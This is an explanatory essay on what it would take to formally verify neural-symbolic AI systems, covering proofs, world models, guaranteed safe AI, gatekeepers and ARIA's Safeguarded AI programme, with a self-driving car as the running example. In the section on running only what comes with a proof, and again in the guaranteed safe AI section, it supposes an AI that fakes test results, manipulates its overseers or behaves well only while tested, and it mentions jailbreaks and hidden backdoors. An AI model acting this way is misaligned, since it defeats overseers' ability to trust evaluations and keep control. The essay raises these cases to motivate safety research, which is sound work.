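# Verifiable safety in AI systems: what it would take to verify a neural-symbolic system

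## What verification means and what a neural-symbolic system is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, in every case the model covers. Engineers have applied it to processor designs, operating systems and flight software, where a single rare fault can do serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether it can do as much for artificial intelligence. Most current AI systems consist largely of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody has written down in checkable terms how a large network reaches its answers. One proposal is to build neural-symbolic systems (many writers prefer "neurosymbolic"), which join trained neural networks to explicit symbols and rules that people can read and analyse using logic. Other researchers would verify the networks directly,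 or put verified limits around unverified networks, and some doubt that proofs can establish much about the physical world.

A car at a stop sign is a simple example. A neural network takes each image from the car's forward camera and outputs either the symbol "stop sign ahead" or nothing. An engineer has written a rule that the car must brake if there is a stop sign ahead. Whether anyone could prove this car safe at stop signs depends on what the proof includes.

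### What goes into a proof

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. "Drive carefully" is too vague to be one. "At every stop sign, the car's speed reaches zero before the line" is closer, though it leaves "stop sign" undefined. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example. The program is f(x) = x, and the specification requires that if the input is within 0.1 of 1, the output is at least 1. The program violates this specification because an input of 0.99 is within the allowed range but gives an output of 0.99. Such an input is called a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the specification doesn't hold. If the specification required only an output of at least 0.9, it would hold for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, and this could be proved in one line.

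Unlike that program, a car has surroundings. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. For the car, it would include speed, slope, braking force and the grip of the road. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the founding paper of a programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees for AI, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that without a world model one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, and not what happens as a result. One could verify that the system issues a brake command, for example, but not that the car stops. The world model need not predict everything. It can list all the things a pedestrian might do, and the proof then has to hold for each of them.

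The verifier is the program that looks for the proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give it three possible answers: true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, for every property of the kind it handles, it can produce either a proof or a counterexample in finite time (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024). That time can be very long, so many practical verifiers give up completeness and keep soundness.

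Verifiers usually rely on over-approximation, which means replacing the real object with a simpler description that includes all of its behaviours and possibly others. Suppose a program computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity treats this as subtracting one number between 0 and 1 from another, and concludes that the result lies between −1 and 1. That range contains the true result, so any property that holds across the whole range also holds for the program. But the verifier cannot confirm that the result stays below 0.5, even though the result is always 0. *FAME* (2026) describes the same outcome for neural networks, where bounds that are too loose leave the verifier in a "don't know" state about a property that is true.

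The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold for the real system: the specification, the models, the checker and the hardware. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that a verifier with a sound design can still have bugs in its code. Verifiers also commonly treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the computer in the car rounds. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in standard double precision with rounding down, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1 on the same machine. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step of a formal proof, makes one part of the trusted base much more dependable, but it cannot fix a specification that states the wrong requirements. Software engineers treat that problem separately, under the name validation. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing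 and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as checking a system against its stated requirements and validation as checking that it delivers the result people wanted.

### Testing and proof

Most safety evidence for AI comes from testing, and a test record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the car approaches 10,000 stop signs, each an independent trial, and stops at all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. The testers can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 under the conditions they tested. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) uses the same method to derive the general rule that after N trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/N. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would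 still mean about one missed sign a year for a commuter who passes ten stop signs a day.

Testing for rarer failures takes far more driving. RAND, the American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could establish the safety of autonomous vehicles, with human drivers as the benchmark. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes RAND's arithmetic. By the same 3/N shortcut, showing at 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles would require 275 million miles without a fatal failure. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

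Even then, the result holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers could become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the miles already recorded a poor guide.

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, so a test set can include only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A proof does not rely on a sample, so it can cover every image in a given range, including those no tester would have thought of. However, it covers only what is in the model. If the world model contains only dry roads, the proof does not apply to icy ones.

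Doubt about the world model also makes the conclusion less certain. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. The value of ε has to come from observation, so a proof about a physical system still requires testing, though much of that testing is of the world model rather than the car.

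### Safety and reliability

Safety means avoiding harm, while reliability means doing the task as intended. People often treat the two as the same, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this is a mistake with practical consequences. They define reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions.

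The Mars Polar Lander was reliable in this sense, and it crashed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The onboard software's engineers had been told that such a signal would indicate touchdown, so the software shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. Unreliable behaviour can also be safe. Dulac and colleagues note that plant operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring their prescribed procedures. A car that will not start is an even plainer example.

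They conclude that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so it cannot be judged from a single part. An engineer can examine a valve to judge whether it is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe. In their terms, a proof that a component meets its specification is a proof of reliability. It proves safety only if the specification rules out harm for the system as a whole.

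### Networks, symbols and the ways of joining them

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. A network that classifies images outputs one number per class, and its answer is the class with the largest number. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the network's answers on the training examples are good.

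The car could use an end-to-end system, in which a single trained network maps raw inputs to outputs, here pixels to brake pressure, with no human-defined representation between them. The network might well brake for stop signs, but no quantity inside it would be designed to mean "stop sign ahead", so an engineer could not write a rule using such a quantity.

A symbolic component uses explicit rules to combine discrete items that people have given meanings. A very small example is the rule "if stop sign ahead, then brake." Its input, "stop sign ahead," is either present or absent, so a complete check covers two cases.

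Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as integrating the capabilities of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which leaves the method of joining them wide open. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types, which Renkhoff and colleagues summarise:

- Symbolic Neuro symbolic: symbols go in and symbols come out, with a network between them, as in machine translation.
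- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic problem solver calls on a network to recognise patterns. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, is the usual example.
- Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic system reasons with them.
- Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: symbolic rules supply the training regime for a network, for instance one that simplifies mathematical expressions.
- Neuro with "Symbolic" as a subscript: rules become templates for structures inside the network.
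- Neuro[Symbolic]: a network is in charge and calls a symbolic engine when it needs one, say to find the shortest path through a maze.

Renkhoff and colleagues say it is often hard to tell which type an application belongs to, and that some of the names are impossible to tell apart when spoken. The car is an example of the first problem. It looks like Neuro | Symbolic, since a network produces the symbol and a rule acts on it. But Kautz put most current self-driving vehicles under Symbolic[Neuro], and the car can equally be described as a rule that calls a recogniser. Renkhoff and colleagues also present a coarser grouping, by Yu and colleagues, based only on which side helps the other: the network helps the reasoning, the reasoning guides or restricts the network, or each helps the other. The car belongs to the first group. Kautz's later work, to judge by University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic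 Reasoning*, has moved towards giving language models formal reasoning tools, which is close to the last of the six types.

A definition that covers most of these systems came only in 2025. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, build it from two parts. One is a logical language, with rules for deciding whether a sentence is true once every symbol has a value. The other is a belief function, usually a neural network, which gives a weight to each possible assignment of values. To draw an inference, the system multiplies the logical value of the sentence by the belief, for each assignment, and adds up the products:

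F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all assignments ω

Here φ is the sentence, l its logical value and b the belief; where there are infinitely many assignments, the sum becomes an integral. Suppose a car has two symbols, "stop sign ahead" and "red light ahead", and the sentence is "there is a stop sign or a red light ahead". The network assigns the stop sign a probability of 0.9 and the red light 0.2, and we treat the two as independent. Three of the four assignments make the sentence true, with beliefs of 0.18 (both), 0.72 (only the sign) and 0.02 (only the light). The fourth makes it false and adds nothing, so the total is 0.92. A rule can then trigger braking whenever the total passes some threshold.

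De Smet and De Raedt place their definition closest to Neuro | Symbolic. They admit that it includes some systems whose semantics is not strictly logical, which reopens the argument over what counts as symbolic. The definition also takes grounding, the link between a symbol and the things in the world it is meant to stand for, as given. This matters for verification because the calculation is the same whether or not the 0.9 was justified. If the camera is pointing at a red advertisement, the sum is still 0.92.

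### Three things one might prove about the car

For the simpler car with its single symbol, one might prove that it issues a brake command whenever "stop sign ahead" is present. This is easy to prove because it is a statement about a few lines of logic.

One might also prove that the network has local robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change its label. Szász and colleagues fix an image x* and a small distance ε, then prove that the network gives every image x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε the same label as x*. If distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, the proof covers every way of changing any or all of the pixels by up to ε each. The label of x* is the one the network itself assigns, which may be incorrect.

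A third option is to prove that the car stops at the sign, which is what a passenger cares about. This does not follow from the other two. A network that detects nothing in any image is perfectly stable, because changing an image never changes its output. The rule is still correct, but the car drives through every stop sign. A more realistic network could recognize most signs but miss a faded one, and miss it in every slightly altered version of the same image.

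The car can also fail to stop in time when the network perceives the sign correctly. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can slow by 7 metres per second every second, a fair figure for a dry road, needs about 14 metres to stop. On ice, where it might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs about 96. If the network first outputs the symbol 40 metres from the sign, the car stops in time on the dry road. On ice it passes the sign at about 38 km/h, even though the network and the rule both worked as designed.

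A proof that the car stops therefore needs further premises. The brakes and the road must allow some minimum deceleration, and the network must output the symbol whenever a stop sign is within a certain distance. Engineers can measure brakes and road grip and choose cautious limits for the world model. The premise about the network is much harder even to state, because stating it mathematically requires defining which possible images show a stop sign. Nobody has such a definition, which is largely why the car uses a trained network.

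## The case for designing AI so that its safety can be proved

Once a team has built the car, it can do little about the missing definition of a stop sign. Some researchers therefore want to address such problems during design. Like chip designers, they would choose an AI system's parts and the connections between them with a later proof in mind.

### Verified AI

The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry have pursued this idea since 2016 under the name "verified AI". They start from the standard question in formal verification, which is whether a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. Engineers can write down all three for a simple device driver. Their main example is a car that brakes by itself, where all three are hard to write down and a proof is hard to find even after that. They divide the work into five challenges and propose three principles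 for each.

The first challenge is modelling the environment. An engineer could let the other vehicles in the model do anything. This would cover everything real vehicles might do, but some behaviour would always cause a crash, so the verifier would reject every design. Seshia and his co-authors would use probabilities where engineers can estimate them reliably, and elsewhere allow any behaviour within limits. They would also use an algorithm to work out the weakest assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, so that the car can monitor those assumptions as it drives. To model human drivers, they would start with a template based on expert knowledge, fit it to data from driving simulators, and keep updating it on the road.

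For specification, they state how the whole car must behave, for example by requiring a minimum distance from any object, rather than trying to define a pedestrian or a stop sign. They then derive what the perception network has to deliver. If the network misses a sign at 200 metres but reports it at 100, the car's safety is unaffected. The proof still needs an assumption about the network, but a narrower one. Their other two principles for specification are to combine yes-or-no requirements with graded ones, for instance by ranking rules in order of importance, and to infer specifications from data where nobody can write them by hand.

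Learned components are difficult because of their size. The networks in the researchers' own experiments have up to 60 million parameters. The researchers want algorithms that replace a network with a simpler abstraction, and networks that give explanations along with their outputs. They also want to analyse networks against meaningful changes, such as a different time of day or car colour, instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. A description of a scene in these terms has far fewer dimensions than an image, so it is easier to search, but someone has to supply a renderer that turns each description back into an image.

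The fourth challenge is computational. A car combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, and no algorithm can settle every verification question for such systems. One response is to measure how close the car comes to violating its specification and search for the worst case, which turns verification into optimisation. Another is to split the system into components, each with a contract under which it guarantees some property if its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. The remaining principle is to generate training and test data at random under formal constraints.

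Finally, they would like engineers to build systems that are correct by construction, instead of verifying them afterwards. Training could enforce a specification on a network, and a learning controller could be restricted to adjusting itself within limits that engineers have computed beforehand. Since some environments will always lack a proof, they add runtime assurance, which means monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a safe action before it crosses a stated limit. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet achieved provably safe end-to-end deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

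### Running only what comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the idea much further in *Provably safe systems*. They consider artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly everything, and assume that it may be hostile or controlled by hostile people. Such an AI could fake good test results and manipulate its overseers, but it could not prove a false theorem. A proof is also easy to check, even when only the AI could have found it. The checker for Metamath, a system that held more than 23,000 machine-checked theorems in 2023, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would therefore have to trust only the specification and the small checker, and could leave the code and the proof to an AI they do not trust.

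The scheme relies on proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro add hardware that runs only programs with such proofs, and they extend the principle to physical machines. They discuss a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design a virus and spread it by drone. Under their scheme, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to get past all of them.

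In the world Tegmark and Omohundro propose, most programs would not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of networks too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and AI would then translate what they had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that conventional software can run a good algorithm just as fast once it exists. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that an AI may need human-level general ability before it can put its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI examine the first one's network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) adds the more hopeful conjecture that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. The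 talk gives success rates for AI that writes code and proofs from a human specification, but no measurement of that share.

Translation into code would not by itself solve the car's problem, because the proof would still need a definition of a stop sign. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable specifications are easy to write, and that the work should start with those. One such specification is that nobody should be able to access a computer without valid credentials.

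A different objection comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to any non-trivial property of what programs compute. If "never causes harm" is such a property, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless, and some computer scientists have concluded that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and a formally verified operating system is also predictable in the respects that matter.

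Tegmark and Omohundro do not discuss the theorem, but their scheme avoids it in the same way. The developer has to write a program that comes with a proof, and the hardware rejects everything else, so nobody has to decide whether a program without a proof is safe. The drawback is that the hardware also rejects harmless programs if nobody has found a proof for them. The reply works best for a program that does not change after it is verified. A system that keeps learning in use needs either a new proof after every change or one proof that covers every change it could make.

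Their paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a capable enough adversary may find out how. This is correct in principle, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for one doesn't show that a system is dangerous. The argument is a good reason to want proofs when a system faces an adversary, but a weaker reason to think that every other approach must fail.

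### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro, described a common framework they call guaranteed safe AI. Unlike the 2023 proposal, it does not require the AI to be built in a particular way. The AI can remain an unreadable neural network as long as someone can verify what it does against a world model and a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it may be easier to write a world model that people understand than to make a capable AI understandable, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a winning strategy. They admit that this is an empirical question and that the answer may vary by domain.

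Advocates of provable safety have reasons beyond the sample-size problem for not relying on testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model so well that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case more testing of the same kind would not help.

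Redundancy can strengthen the evidence from testing. If a car's camera and radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will miss only one obstacle in a million. But independence is an assumption about the world, and mud on the front of the car could make both fail. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for engineering from explicit models, but weaker evidence for formal proof, which played no part in most of that improvement.

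They grade the options for each of the three components by how much safety each option would give if it worked. The scales are separate, so a 4 in one column is not equivalent to a 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
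| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, open to comparison with human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
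| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that AI has assembled and people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic methods that would cover every input given infinite time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any moment |
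| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only the top three levels of the verifier scale are considered to give strong guarantees. A single system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors rigorously and human society less so. The car might realistically combine a level 3 world model, with equations for braking and grip that experts have audited, and a level 4 specification, which defines "stop sign" as whatever a particular network recognises as one. The proof would then inherit that network's mistakes.

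The guarantee itself can be written in one line:

for every w in W: P_w(π violates φ) ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, the rule the AI uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed, and φ is the specification. W is a set of world models, P_w is the probability according to model w, and ε is the highest failure probability that people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set ε through collective deliberation, as regulators do for other dangerous technologies.

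W is a set because engineers do not always know the odds. When they do, the framework calls the uncertainty Bayesian, and a single model can include it. Otherwise any single figure would be a guess, and the framework calls the uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

Suppose that the car always approaches at 50 km/h and brakes fully when its network reports a sign. It needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, 24 on a wet road and 96 on ice. Suppose also that the car is less than 14 metres from the sign when the network first reports it in 1 in 100,000 approaches, less than 24 metres away in 1 in 10,000, and never more than 90 metres away. The probability of failure is then 1 in 100,000 on dry roads, 1 in 10,000 on wet roads, and 1 on ice. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee holds when W contains only the dry and wet models, but fails if W also contains the ice model.

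Suppose an engineer instead uses one averaged model, in which one approach in 5,000 is icy. The overall probability of failure is at most about 3 in 10,000, so the car passes, even though it will run every stop sign on an icy morning. The one-in-5,000 figure is also a guess about where customers will drive. With a set of models, the car has to be safe in each one, and nobody has to make that guess.

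This caution limits how fast the car can drive. If the car can count on seeing the sign only from 40 metres, it must approach at about 32 km/h or less to be safe on ice. It must drive this slowly even in July, unless the model allows it to rule out ice with a thermometer. The larger W becomes, the more slowly the car has to drive, until no useful policy passes. Seshia and his colleagues found the same difficulty with models in which other drivers can do anything.

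### How a gatekeeper would decide

One way to use the guarantee is to verify each action as the AI proposes it, rather than the whole AI in advance. A gatekeeper between the AI and the world lets an action through only if it comes with an adequate proof. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI restrict its channels to the outside, for example by allowing it only to answer questions. A gatekeeper also restricts what may pass through those channels.

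Suppose that the car is 60 metres from a stop sign at 50 km/h, and an AI planner proposes to hold that speed for one more second. The gatekeeper proceeds as follows:

1. It works out the result of the proposal. After one second the car will have 46 metres left.
2. It computes the stopping distance in every model in W. The dry road needs 14 metres and the wet road 24, so if W contains only these, the car can still stop in time.
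3. If every model meets the limit, it accepts the action. If any model fails, or if it cannot find a proof either way, it rejects the action and a simple backup controller takes over.

If W also includes packed snow, on which the car needs 48 metres to stop, the gatekeeper rejects the proposal. The car brakes at once and stops with about 12 metres to spare. The gatekeeper therefore has to reject an unsafe proposal while a safe alternative still exists. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about switching an AI off, which is not a safe response when the AI is driving a moving car.

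This example has no randomness, so each model gives a failure probability of 0 or 1. If the models included chance, the gatekeeper would compute an upper bound on the failure probability in each one and compare the largest bound with ε. It could also approve a plan for a limited time only, which makes the proof easier because fewer things can happen in ten seconds than in ten years. None of this helps if the real road is unlike every model in W. Critics emphasize this problem, and monitors can only partly solve it.

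### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build a gatekeeper of this kind began in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple directed the programme, which has a budget of £59 million. Under its first thesis, the programme would show that the most capable AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical tools. Another would give £18 million to a single non-profit body for the machine learning, according to the archived funding calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The third would apply the gatekeeper to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

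In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to pay for, and he already considered it more likely than not that he would select no team. If anything, this reason strengthens the original argument, because it meant that AI that can write models and proofs would arrive sooner and at no cost to the programme.

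ARIA's next decision is harder to reconcile with the 2024 plan. In 2026 it dropped the planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and progress in AI had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper restrains only AI systems whose operators install one, so if anyone can obtain a dangerous model, even a perfect gatekeeper at a power station gives limited protection. Tegmark and Omohundro had foreseen this problem, so they wanted the hardware itself to check proofs, but that would require even wider agreement.

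By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. In that month's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to tooling and says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now aims at resilience instead, by making software and infrastructure harder to attack, whoever controls the attacking AI. This judgement about politics and timing weakens one hope in the 2024 framework, that proof certificates would help parties who distrust each other reach agreements, as verification did for nuclear treaties. It has no bearing on whether the guarantee can be achieved, because ARIA did not try a gatekeeper on a physical system and find that it failed.

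The change does postpone the test that would have been most informative about that question. The first-round projects will run to their planned end, and researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to build mathematical models of its supply chains. Ammann also keeps energy, transport and medical devices on the list for later. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its new funding is going to cybersecurity first.

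ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because AI is making attackers more capable and partly because there is a precedent. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that put formally verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components held up under sustained attack by expert testers. The method did not spread because the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this. It has funded eight projects, on subjects from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each for further teams. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break what they build.

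Computer security is also a field in which people can often write the specification. Dalrymple's leading example in the interview was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. For the proof, a firewall's surroundings are largely data packets, and its designers can state exactly which ones it must block. Eight successful projects would be strong evidence that AI can make proofs practical for software that people use, but a car's designers would still have to model the road and define what counts as a stop sign. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will be needed mainly in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and one strand of the programme aims to help people audit those.

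## The case for explicit representation

A firewall is easier to specify than a self-driving car partly because data packets are divided into fields with fixed meanings, whereas a car's camera delivers only pixel values. Advocates of neural-symbolic AI want engineers to give the car symbols such as "stop sign ahead" and to state and check its requirements using those symbols.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this argument in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They wrote that systems that only learn statistical patterns would remain unreliable, and that trustworthy AI would need explicit knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. Later writers have made a more specific case about verification.

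### Requirements in the system's own vocabulary

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) worked with 22 videos of street scenes in which each object has a box around it and some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "crossing" and "red traffic light". They wrote 243 rules that the labels on every box must obey. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. They left out rules that people break, such as requiring pedestrians to use crossings.

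They then trained six leading video-recognition networks in the usual way, without the rules. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and all six networks sometimes reported a light that was both red and green. The more accurate networks were not reliably more consistent. The 90% includes omissions as well as contradictions, because a box with no labels breaks two of the rules. Even so, anyone could have ruled out these mistakes in advance. Each rule takes only a line of logic because the network's outputs are the labels themselves, whereas an end-to-end system has no such labels.

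Medicine has similar requirements. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues trained models to predict this risk for each period from one year to ten. For over 99% of patients, the risk predicted by the neural networks fell at some point as the period grew longer. The paper argues that developers should write formal requirements before they collect any data, since a fault costs more to repair the later they find it.

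Written rules can also expose errors in the data. ROAD-R dropped a rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some of the human-made labels broke it. The labelling mistakes therefore weakened the specification. A carmaker would have to correct the labels rather than drop the rule.

### Checking and repairing the rules

Forty-one labels, each present or absent, can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways. A standard logic program calculated that exactly 4,985,868 of these combinations satisfy all 243 rules. Similar programs can determine whether a set of rules contradicts itself or whether one rule follows from the others, and all these answers cover every combination of labels.

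Explicit rules also help after something has gone wrong. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) lists verification, traceability and correction as the three things an auditor needs. If the car runs a stop sign, its log shows whether the stop-sign symbol was missing or the rule failed to act on it. With an end-to-end network, investigators often have to fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour, and that model may not reflect what the network computed.

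Suppose the log shows that the rules did not cover a stop sign held up by a road worker. An engineer can add a rule and recheck the whole set. Correcting a network usually means retraining it, which can damage what it had already learned. If the log instead shows that the symbol for the sign was missing, the fault is in the network, and the explicit rules have only helped locate it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

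*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines with three levels of perception and three of planning and control. The top perception level is a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "pedestrian crossing road". Each level has its own specifications. In the scene graph, pedestrians and vehicles must not occupy the same space. At the lowest perception level, the combined sensor readings must be accurate to within 0.1 metres. The planning and control specifications range from staying on the permitted route down to keeping the steering angle within physical limits.

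The paper promises formal guarantees at all three levels, but its methods are weaker at the lower two. Theorem provers and similar tools would verify the top-level programs, while the lower levels, which contain the neural networks, would mostly rely on testing and runtime monitors. Many of the specifications would come from training data and language models, so people would have to check the specifications too. In the paper's one early result, a network learned to build better scene graphs from video when its training penalized disagreement with a logical description of the scene. This is evidence that specifications can help a network learn, but it doesn't prove anything about the network's behavior.

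Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) set out a broader agenda in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, which came out of a programme on robots and vehicles at AAAI 2026, an AI research conference. They observe that a goal like "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while people cannot interpret pixels or a network's internal values. They want to use symbolic descriptions, such as scene graphs, to connect the two. Engineers could then verify perception and planning separately, with contracts between them, instead of attempting a proof of the whole system, which they consider computationally intractable. The same descriptions would define which situations tests must cover and what a monitor should watch for on the road.

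According to the agenda, this approach probably would not produce a complete proof. The symbols would have to represent the network's uncertainty, and the machine would need a safe fallback because conditions on the road may violate the assumptions. The agenda is a research plan and reports no verified system.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The scale for assurances begins with networks trained without any stated requirements and ends with networks whose structure makes a violation impossible. In between are systems penalized during training for violating requirements, and others that block forbidden outputs. The treatment is only qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, but it separates the question of whether a system uses explicit symbols from the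 question of how much assurance it offers. Advocates sometimes conflate the two, although a system with many explicit symbols can still offer almost no assurance.

### Four designs compared

What an engineer can prove depends on where the rules enter the system and what they control.

| Design | What one can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules added to the training loss | Nothing about any single output | Whether the output obeys the rules |
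| An output layer that enforces the rules | Every output obeys the rules | Whether the output is correct |
| A network feeding a logic program or planner | The conclusions follow from the symbols | Whether the symbols are correct |
| A language model writing formulas for a solver | The solver's answer is right for the formula | Whether the formula means what the question meant |

### Rules in the training loss

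Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures the network's errors. A developer can add a penalty for breaking rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues used this one in their road experiments:

penalty = α · Σ (1 − t(r)), summed over all rules r

Here t(r) is the degree to which the outputs satisfy rule r, from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the rules matter. t(r) must allow partial degrees because training works by small improvements, and a plain "true" or "false" doesn't show which way to adjust the system.

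Suppose the car's network scores both "stop sign ahead" and "brake", and the rule is that the first implies the second. One common formula gives the rule's degree of truth as 1 − s(1 − b), where s is the score for the sign and b the score for braking. If the network gives the sign 0.9 and braking 0.4, the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the penalty is 0.54α. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the braking score, but also by lowering the score for the sign.

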